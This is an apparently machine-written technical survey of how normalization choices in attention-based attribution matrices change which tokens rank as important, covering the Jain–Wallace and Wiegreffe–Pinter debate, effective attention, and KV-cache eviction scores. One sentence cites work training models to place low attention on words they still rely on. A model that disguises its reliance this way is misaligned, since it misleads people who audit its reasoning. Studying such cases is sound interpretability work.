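# How normalization choices in attribution matrices change interpretive conclusions

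## What an attribution matrix is and what normalizing it can change

An attribution matrix is a table of scores for a text that a language model has processed. The entry in row i and column j measures how much token j influences position i, where tokens are the words or word fragments that the model reads and writes. Researchers use these tables to find out which part of a prompt most influenced an answer, and engineers use them to decide which parts of a long text a model can drop from memory. Raw scores are usually hard to compare, so almost everyone rescales them with a rule called a normalization, such as dividing each row by its total, setting negative scores to zero or taking absolute values. Some normalizations only change the units, while others change which token ranks highest, and the finished heat map looks much the same in both cases.

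Most attribution matrices come from the attention step of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text forward, require some extra algebra to produce a comparable matrix.

### How attention mixes tokens

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer happens separately at each position. Attention moves information between positions, which is why people look to it for a token-to-token table.

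An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key of every token j, which is larger when the two vectors point in more similar directions, and divides it by a constant. It then applies softmax to the resulting row of numbers, exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. This gives the attention weights, $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. In a model that generates text from left to right, position i can draw only on tokens 1 to i, so the matrix of attention weights has zeros above the diagonal.

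The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and an output matrix maps the sum back to the width of the main vector. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write one head's output as a sum with one vector per token:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = v_j W_O$$

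Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token j, $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $\tilde{v}_j$ is the projected value vector. A layer adds the outputs of many heads, so the full attention step is the same sum taken over both heads and tokens. Attention weights alone can mislead because a token's contribution also depends on the length of its projected value vector. A token with weight 0.8 and a projected value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a token with weight 0.2 and a projected value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4.

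Two other parts of the layer matter for attribution: the residual connection and layer normalization. The residual connection adds $o_i$ to the vector already at position i, so the position can keep most of its earlier content whatever the heads do. Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. It is a step inside the model, separate from the normalization of attribution scores. In BERT, an older model that reads a whole passage at once, one layer normalization follows the attention step and a second follows the feed-forward block above it, as *GlobEnc* (2022) explains. In the newer models that *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) analyzes, layer normalization comes before attention. An attribution matrix can cover only the computation up to $o_i$, or it can also include the residual connection and layer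 normalization. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses the second kind to shorten prompts.

### Where the choices enter

Turning the equation into a finished matrix requires five decisions: what to measure, how to reduce each vector to a number, how to handle signs, which total to set to one, and how to pool heads, rows and layers.

An analyst can use the attention weight in the equation by itself, or multiply it by the length of the value vector (value-weighted attention) or of the projected value vector (norm-based attribution). Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight is the signed component of the weighted, projected vector along the output's direction. Other methods are meant to split the output of an entire layer into one vector per token, with no remainder.

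Once the measurement yields a vector for each token, the method used to reduce that vector to a number can decide the result. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted artificial tokens in the training texts of classifiers and made those tokens determine the label. The trained models scored close to 100% on test texts whose labels followed the planted rule, while models without that training scored 50%, so there was little doubt about which tokens mattered. The researchers then computed the gradient of the output with respect to each token's vector, which measures how fast the output changes as each coordinate changes. When they scored BERT's tokens by the length of the gradient, the planted tokens made up 87% to 100% of the top-ranked ones, depending on the dataset. When they used the mean of the gradient's coordinates instead, the share fell to between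 34% and 46%, probably in large part because coordinates of opposite sign cancel in a mean but not in a length. However, length did much worse on an older recurrent classifier, and for one shortcut in a dataset of toxic comments the mean did better than length, 59% to 37%. In a film review the paper uses as an example, the token "eastwood" ranked highest by gradient length and lowest by the dot product of the gradient with the token's own vector.

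When attribution scores are signed, an analyst has to decide whether a token that pushes against the output counts as influential. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, takes absolute values before scoring anything, which makes opposition and support look alike. It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both orders. A feature with scores of +3 and −3 on two samples gets 0 if the scores are averaged first and 3 if absolute values are taken first. A feature with scores of +1 and +1 gets 1 either way, so the order changes which feature ranks higher.

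Dividing scores by their total so that they sum to one is harmless for a single row of positive scores, but it can badly distort scores with mixed signs. Scores of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so division turns them into 30 and −29. If the total is negative, division reverses the order. Contribution weights avoid this problem because their total is the squared length of the output divided by itself, which is always one, though single entries can still be negative or exceed one. Cunningham and Cirone give two versions of these weights, one that sums to one within each head and one that sums to one across all heads and tokens in a layer. In the second version, a head that writes almost nothing gets almost no share, whereas attention weights sum to one in every head, however little it writes. Some authors divide by the largest score instead of the total. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based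 Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that this suits visual display but adds noise to numerical comparisons between maps, because the maximum varies greatly from sample to sample.

Pooling is the last step in most pipelines, and papers often describe it in a single line. *DepthKV* (2026), a method for discarding stored tokens, combines attention weights across heads and then sums each token's column, with or without the length of the value vector as a factor. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages blocks of a token matrix to get a sentence matrix. Averaging dilutes the score of one decisive word in a long sentence, while summing would favor long sentences because they have more tokens.

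### Which rescalings can change a ranking

Dividing one row by its positive total multiplies every score in it by the same number, so the order inside the row stays put. The trouble starts when someone adds up rows. Take two tokens, X and Y, and two positions:

| | X | Y | X, row set to one | Y, row set to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Position 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
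| Sum | 6.1 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

X has the higher total before normalization and Y has the higher total after it, although X still scores higher in the first row and Y in the second. The first row sums to 10 and the second to 1, so the first position counts ten times as much in the raw total. Normalizing gives the positions equal weight. Neither choice is correct in general. Normalizing discards information if the row totals reflect how much the layer wrote at each position. But the totals may instead reflect an arbitrary difference of scale, in which case keeping them lets one position dominate the result.

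Normalization can also change how attention heads rank. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) divides each head's score by either its layer's total or the whole model's total before sorting. If the two rows above are two layers with two heads each, dividing by the model's total ranks the head with 6 first, while dividing by each layer's total ranks the head with 0.9 first.

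Other common operations divide along similar lines:

| Operation | Order within a row | Order after summing rows |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the whole matrix by one positive number | Kept | Kept |
| Divide each row by its own positive total | Kept | Can change |
| Square non-negative scores | Kept | Can change |
| Apply softmax to each row | Kept | Can change |
| Clip negative scores to zero | Kept, but all negatives tie | Can change |
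| Take absolute values of signed scores | Can change | Can change |

Even a seemingly harmless step like squaring can change how tokens rank when their scores are added over several queries. *DropKV* (2026), another method for discarding stored tokens, squares its scores for speed and notes that this preserves the ranking for a single query. Over two queries, however, a token with scores of 3 and 0 ranks below one with scores of 2 and 2 when the scores are simply added (3 versus 4), but above it when they are squared first (9 versus 8).

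The same effect can occur in a method that isn't described in terms of rows. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. Explaining a token's probability and explaining the logarithm of that probability gave rankings of the prompt tokens that correlated at only 0.47, where 1 means identical order. At any single point on the path, the two gradients differ by a positive factor and so rank the tokens identically. But the factor changes from point to point, so when the gradients are added up, the points act like the rows in the table above. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that switching from raw output scores to probabilities altered their results for Integrated Gradients but made little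 difference for plain gradients.

One published finding from outside language modeling depends on the normalization. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested whether models that match captions to pictures shift attribution toward a cake after "the boy will eat", before the word "cake" appears, as people shift their gaze. With raw scores, the effect was significant in none of four models. It was significant in all four when negative scores were clipped to zero, in three when every score was shifted so that the lowest became zero, and in two after softmax. In one model, the estimate went from −4.42, too noisy to distinguish from zero, to a clearly positive 0.26 under the shift. Adding the same amount to every object's score cannot change the target's lead over the average of the others,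 so the change presumably comes from also dividing by the total, a step Shankar and colleagues describe for the clipped version. They had prior reasons to distrust negative scores, but they compared the normalizations on the same 18 pictures used for the main result, so the significant results in all four models with clipping are weaker evidence than they appear.

Summing columns creates a further problem because the columns of a triangular matrix have different lengths. Suppose each of four tokens attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it. The rows are 1; ½, ½; ⅓, ⅓, ⅓; and ¼ four times. The column sums are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the first token appears about eight times as important as the last, even though the model treats them all alike. *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version: if queries and keys are random and independent, each token's expected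 column sum is lower than that of the token before it. Real queries and keys are not random, but the bias also appears in practice. On a text of 3,600 tokens in LLaMA-2, a method using this kind of score discarded tokens beyond about position 1,500 disproportionately often.

*ZipCache* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead divides each column's sum by its number of non-zero entries. On a mathematics prompt with worked examples, the question at the end scored low under the plain sum and high under the average. Cunningham and Cirone also average over later positions. Averaging reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the four-token case, the averages are 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, because early rows share their total among fewer tokens. *Evict3R* (2025), written for a vision model, argues for correcting for both the length of each row and the time a token has been present. Multiplying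 each row by its length before averaging gives all four tokens the same score.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two normalizations disagree, the one whose top tokens make sense is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

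Usefulness does not show that an attribution is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgments of quality out of any test of faithfulness. By that standard, the mathematics prompt from He and colleagues is weak evidence for averaging, because it rests on a reader's sense that the question ought to matter. Their compression results are better evidence. On Mistral-7B, they shrank the stored data almost fivefold and lost 0.38% in accuracy, though other parts of their method also contributed to this result.

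Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail in some cases. Recent work still uses this view, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Much of the long dispute over attention weights is about which test to accept.

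Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of gradient-based and related methods, that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right about many disagreements, including the one between X and Y, which depends on whether a position that writes more should count for more. But it is too pessimistic as a general rule, because Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens their classifiers relied on, and for BERT the mean of the gradient usually failed to find them.

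## Attention weights and the dispute over whether they explain predictions

The simplest attribution matrix is the matrix of attention weights. A transformer already computes it, and its rows need no further normalization. Reading the weights as measures of importance requires three assumptions: that different weights would have produced a different output, that the vector at position j still represents the token at position j, and that the model's later processing of the mixed vectors preserves the ranking of the tokens. Researchers disputed all three in 2019 and 2020.

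Most of the dispute concerned a kind of classifier that is no longer widely used. Its recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention step gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one row of weights, so researchers don't have to choose how to pool weights across heads or layers.

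### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and tested this with two. A word's leave-one-out score is the size of the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. Its gradient score is the absolute value of the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Like attention weights, neither score is ever negative, so the measures are comparable in that respect. The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranges cover the different classes or subtasks.

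| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
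| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Simple reasoning puzzles | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The averaging encoder in the last column transforms each word independently of its neighbors. Attention weights and gradient scores agree more for this encoder on every task, partly because the gradient score contains the attention weight. When a hidden state depends only on its own word, the score equals $\alpha_t$ times a factor for the word's content. In a recurrent encoder, each word affects many hidden states, so the score is much less closely tied to $\alpha_t$.

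A long text contains many irrelevant words, which are ranked more or less at random, and this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace conceded this, and that agreement might be good among the top few words. But on nearly every task, the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, and noise should have lowered agreement in all the comparisons. Even their main critics found this part of the paper convincing, but it doesn't establish which measure is wrong. Different ways of reducing a gradient to one number also disagree with each other, and Jain and Wallace said they did not regard gradients as ground truth.

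### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts, shuffling barely changed the prediction even though one word had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while changing a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the model's weights favored "waste" and the alternative weights favored "was", but both gave a prediction of 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive. The difference between the two sets of weights was often close to the maximum possible under their measure. The main exception was hospital notes classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because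 a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the best-known reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that a search of this kind has far too much freedom. In a two-class model, the final layer in effect reduces each hidden state to one number, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those numbers. If three words have the numbers 2, 0 and 1, then weights of ½, ½ and 0 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The film reviews have 179 words on average, which leaves many more ways to reach the same prediction. The real model must compute its weights from learned parameters that work for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

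Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions with uniform weights. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. It fell by only 0.004 for news topics and 0.008 for the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped the news and sports tasks, since learned attention weights can hardly explain a model that does nearly as well with uniform ones. Jain and Wallace had also found the weakest agreement on the sports posts.

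Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that change alone. The weights varied little for single-sentence sentiment but a great deal for clinical notes without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found in those notes less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the text-by-text search with a trained adversary, a full second model that learns to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the first model's. On all four remaining tasks, they found adversaries whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's and whose weights differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The original claim therefore held up under a stricter test, although the weights can move less freely than the earlier search had suggested. Bastings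 and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe a more worrying variant by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still relying on them.

The most original of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments transferred weights to a simpler network, which sees each word in isolation. They fixed this network's attention weights in advance and trained the rest. Its F1 scores were:

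| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the ordinary recurrent model helped the simple network more than weights it learned on its own, so they pick out informative words. The adversary's weights were mostly unhelpful. That isn't surprising for diabetes, where the adversary's own score in this comparison had fallen to 0.690. On the two sentiment tasks, however, it still scored 0.815 and 0.905, even though the simple network did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones.

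Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily imitate. That seems right, but it is a claim about which words are useful for the task, and a model need not rely on every useful word. The adversary may also have failed because its encoder copied the content of "waste" into the hidden state at "was". A large weight on "was" would then correctly reflect what the adversary uses, but it wouldn't help a network that sees only the word "was".

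### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They examined only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, not whether each hidden state still represents its word. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Some attended to words and others to sentences.

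To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Without the rescaling, the mixed vector would shrink toward zero, and the final layer would face inputs unlike any it met in training. The rescaling has a consequence of its own. If m is the original weighted average, then removing item t changes it by

$$m' - m = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(m - h_t).$$

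A hidden state close to the average can have a large weight but make almost no difference. This may be common, since Mohankumar and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, found that the hidden states of recurrent encoders are very similar to one another.

In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of texts. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, because several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic. They also tried removing a randomly chosen sentence instead. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the top sentence, so the weights were still useful for finding sentences that affected the decision.

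One study removed items in ranked order until the model's decision flipped, on the reasoning that a good ranking should flip it after few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order but often lost to ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. This is striking because the gradient order ignores the size of the weights and reflects only how strongly each hidden state pushes toward the chosen class. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better still. Attention weights therefore lack, among other things, information about the vectors being weighted, which value-weighted and norm-based measures try to supply.

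In many models, all the rankings had to remove a large fraction of the items before the decision changed, even where attention covered hundreds of words. An explanation that long isn't much use to a reader, however faithful it is. The experiments covered only classifiers, where a decision can survive a lot of damage. Serrano and Smith warned that in translation or language modeling almost any change might alter the output, so this kind of test would need a different threshold. (Removal tests also have general problems, whatever the model.)

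### Why weights need not be unique

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to transformers and proved that different attention weights can give the same output, instead of searching for such weights. The proof uses a matrix T whose n rows are the projected value vectors of n tokens, so a row of attention weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. In BERT, the value vectors of one head have 64 dimensions, and the output matrix can't add any, so at most 64 rows of T are linearly independent. If the text has more than 64 tokens, there is therefore some non-zero row $z$ with $zT = 0$, and adding $z$ to the weights changes them but not the output.

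To be a valid set of attention weights, the new row must also sum to one and have no negative entries. Requiring it to sum to one removes one more dimension. Softmax weights are all above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of $z$ won't make any of them negative. For a text of n tokens and a head of dimension d, the weights can therefore vary in at least n − d − 1 independent directions. For a 512-token text in BERT, that is at least 447.

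Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give an output of 0.1. Weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 also give 0.1, but the highest-ranked token is now the first instead of the second.

Brunner and colleagues proposed a repair called effective attention: subtract from each row the part that T maps to zero, and keep the rest. The remainder gives the same output but can contain negative numbers and no longer sums to one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted something closer to a probability distribution. They subtract only the part that affects neither the output nor the row total. In the example, the versions look like this:

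| Version of the row | Value 1 | Value 0 | Value −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Alternative weights | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Naim and Asher's version | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1 |

All four rows produce the same output. Effective attention gives no weight to the token with the largest attention weight, which is reasonable because that token contributes a zero vector. But this row can't be rescaled to sum to one, because its total is zero. Naim and Asher's version keeps the total but gives the same token a third of the credit. They also claim that their version never produces negative weights, but with the same three values, it turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Brunner and colleagues had considered imposing a fixed total and decided against it, reasoning that the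 result would no longer separate what affects the output from what doesn't. They also thought that the signs might be informative.

In BERT, effective attention and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, but their correlation falls as texts get longer than that. Ordinary attention in the middle layers peaks at the marker that separates BERT's input segments, an early example of an attention sink. That peak disappears in effective attention, where periods and commas generally receive more weight than the special markers.

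In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj et al. (2021) found a gap in the argument. The rank of the matrix of query-key dot products can't exceed the key dimension, so some of the alternative weights may be impossible to produce with any queries and keys. Bhardwaj et al. concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than the original proof suggested, though not always unique. They proposed using shorter keys or longer value vectors, and saw no loss in performance on ten text classification datasets.

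The non-uniqueness of attention weights is easy to overstate, because software can report the weights a head used without inferring them from its output. However, a row of weights can contain large differences that cancel out in the next step. When that happens, ranking tokens by weight partly reflects differences that never reach the rest of the model.

### What is left of a word at its position

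Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder caused their results. A recurrent encoder can mix any word into any hidden state, so a weight on the hidden state at "waste" isn't a weight on the word itself. Serrano and Smith tested this by changing the encoder. With an encoder that uses only nearby words, decisions flipped after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. Without any encoder, they flipped even sooner, and ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. Because the attention step stayed the same, this is good evidence that mixing causes much of the problem.

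Transformers mix words too, layer after layer. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by taking the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to every input word and dividing each gradient's length by the sum of the lengths. A word's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other word had the largest share. These percentages depend on the normalization, since each vector's shares must add up to 100%. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been under 2%, and even in the last layer the typical word contributed several times that much to its own position.

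A word can still be recognizable when its share is small. After fitting a linear map, Brunner and colleagues could identify 93% of the input words from the last layer's vectors. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden vectors lose much of their similarity to the original word vectors by the middle layers, and concludes that word-level explanations collapse. But the paper gives no figures for this result, and it compares the vectors directly, without fitting a linear map, so it can miss information that the model has only moved to other directions. Its more useful warning is that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the word vectors were shuffled or noise was added to the attention scores, so a map can look plausible for reasons that may have little to do with what the model computed.

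### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argued that the dispute had overlooked an obvious alternative, saliency methods such as gradients and leave-one-out scores. Most people who read attention weights as explanations are developers who want to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to measure this. They follow the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one step along it. Researchers had even been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could use the gradients directly. Computing a gradient takes little extra work, since it requires only one more backward pass through the model.

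Bastings and Filippova did not endorse any particular method. The length of a gradient measures only how sensitive the output is to a word, while the gradient's dot product with the word's vector is meant to measure how much the word contributed. Deleting words creates unnatural inputs, which may themselves cause a drop in the prediction. No list of scores for single words can fully explain a model that combines them in complicated ways. They also accepted that attention remains worth studying as a mechanism and that it can be useful for other goals, such as helping people complete a task faster.

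Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, later worked out the relationship exactly for a small transformer classifier with one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, the gradient of the output f with respect to a token's input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top w + \frac{w^\top (v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^\top q\right].$$

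Here $v_t$ is the token's value vector, $\bar v$ is the weighted average of all value vectors, $w$ is the final layer's weights, $q$ is the query, and $d$ is the query's dimension. The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing its attention weight. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which is why attention weights and gradients often correlate.

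The formula also shows that the ranking of tokens can depend on how one reduces the gradient to a number. If the attention weights are held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the second term drops out, and the length of the gradient ranks the tokens exactly as the attention weights do. The dot product with $e_t$ becomes $\alpha_t\,w^\top v_t$, which can be negative and can rank the tokens quite differently. Someone who used only the length would conclude that attention is a perfect guide to importance in this model, but might conclude the opposite from the dot product alone.

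Lopardo and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for LIME, which blanks out random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For a long text of distinct words, a word's LIME score is roughly 1.5 times the difference between its own contribution, $\alpha_t\,w^\top v_t$, and the contribution of the placeholder that replaces it. If the final layer's weights $w$ are orthogonal to the word's value vector $v_t$, the word's own contribution is zero, however large its attention weight $\alpha_t$. In their example sentence, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the dot product marked it as counting against a positive verdict. Only the average and maximum of attention over heads ranked "popular" first.

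The formulas show that attention weights in this model leave out the sign of a token's contribution and everything the later layer does to it. The model has no residual connection and only one layer, so the formulas don't carry over to full-sized transformers. But adding more layers after the attention step seems unlikely to make it safer to ignore them. Lopardo and colleagues sided with Bastings and Filippova on saliency methods, a judgment about usefulness that the formulas support but can't prove.

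### Shifting attention in decoder models

One objection to most of these experiments is that text classification is poorly suited to studying attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which random attention weights barely affected text classifiers, while uniform weights made translation models perform much worse. Language models that generate text resemble the translation models in this respect, because a standard transformer can move information between positions only through attention.

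Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on attention in generative models. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models, all small by current standards, the largest having 3.2 billion parameters. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation serve as relays that help a model retain earlier context. To test this, they added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens before softmax, in every layer and head. With the largest constant, the average attention weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT. These are relative increases in very small weights, and Dangal and Shakya checked them only at a distance of five tokens.

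The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. It improved OPT by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances but worsened it by an average of 0.3 points at longer ones. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 points, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya concluded that attention reflects what a model does but does not cause it, and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden vectors contain.

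The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper defines no separate measure of behavior for this test. It reports the effects as changes in "degradation", but the only percentage it defines under that name is the decline of attention weight with distance, which isn't a measure of behavior. The intervention also raised attention to one class of tokens everywhere at once, so its failure to help doesn't show that a particular head's attention to a particular name or number is unimportant.

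A second experiment tested whether models could recall a made-up name after a gap of filler text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above all three distractors in 84% of trials, and the smaller LLaMA model did so in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as evidence against a link between attention and recall. Yet attention declined less with distance in OPT, which also had better recall, as we would expect if the two were linked. The results within each model support their view better. Between distances of 10 and 80 tokens, attention weights fell sharply while recall rose from about 36% in both models, although the spacing between the competing facts also changed.

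Dangal and Shakya also warn that methods for compressing a model's memory may discard important tokens if they use attention weights to choose what to discard. The warning is reasonable, but compression tolerates more errors in the ranking than explanation does. It can succeed even when the top tokens are in the wrong order, as long as the lowest-ranked tokens are dispensable.

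## Counting the size and direction of value vectors

Attention weights are only the coefficients in the sum that a head computes, so a measure built from them alone leaves out the vectors being summed. Since 2020, researchers have proposed measures that include the length of those vectors, and later measures also include their direction. Each correction is reasonable, but the resulting measures can rank the same tokens in entirely different orders.

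A made-up head with four tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how this happens:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Projected value vector | (−0.6, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 8) | (0, −12) |
| Weighted vector | (−0.3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.3, 1.2) | (0, −1.2) |

Each weighted vector is the attention weight times the projected value vector, and the four weighted vectors add up to the head's output, (1, 0). The tokens rank A, B, C, D by attention weight. But A's vector is short and points away from the output, B's weighted vector equals the output, and D's weighted vector cancels most of C's.

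### Measuring length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed scoring each token by the length of its weighted vector. Because an attention weight is never negative, it can move outside the length:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

This method, called norm-based attribution, gives lengths of 0.3 for A, 1.0 for B, 1.24 for C and 1.2 for D in the example. The order is therefore C, D, B, A, with the token that has the largest attention weight last. Unlike the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues, norm-based attribution can differ from the attention weights in a text of any length.

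A token's score is the length of its vector. The head's output is the sum of these vectors, so the score equals the distance the output would move if the token were removed and the other weights stayed the same.

Lengths don't add up to the length of the output, however. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in a text over several passes, uses the triangle inequality to show that the weighted lengths only give an upper limit:

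$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$$

If most of the attention weight goes to tokens with very short vectors, the head can write very little. (The paper applies this limit to value vectors before the output matrix, but it also holds after it.) Long vectors can still produce a small output, though, because they can cancel. In the example, the lengths total 3.74 but the output has length 1, because C and D mostly cancel. Dividing each length by 3.74 gives C a third of the total and D almost as much, but these are shares of the length before cancellation, not of the output.

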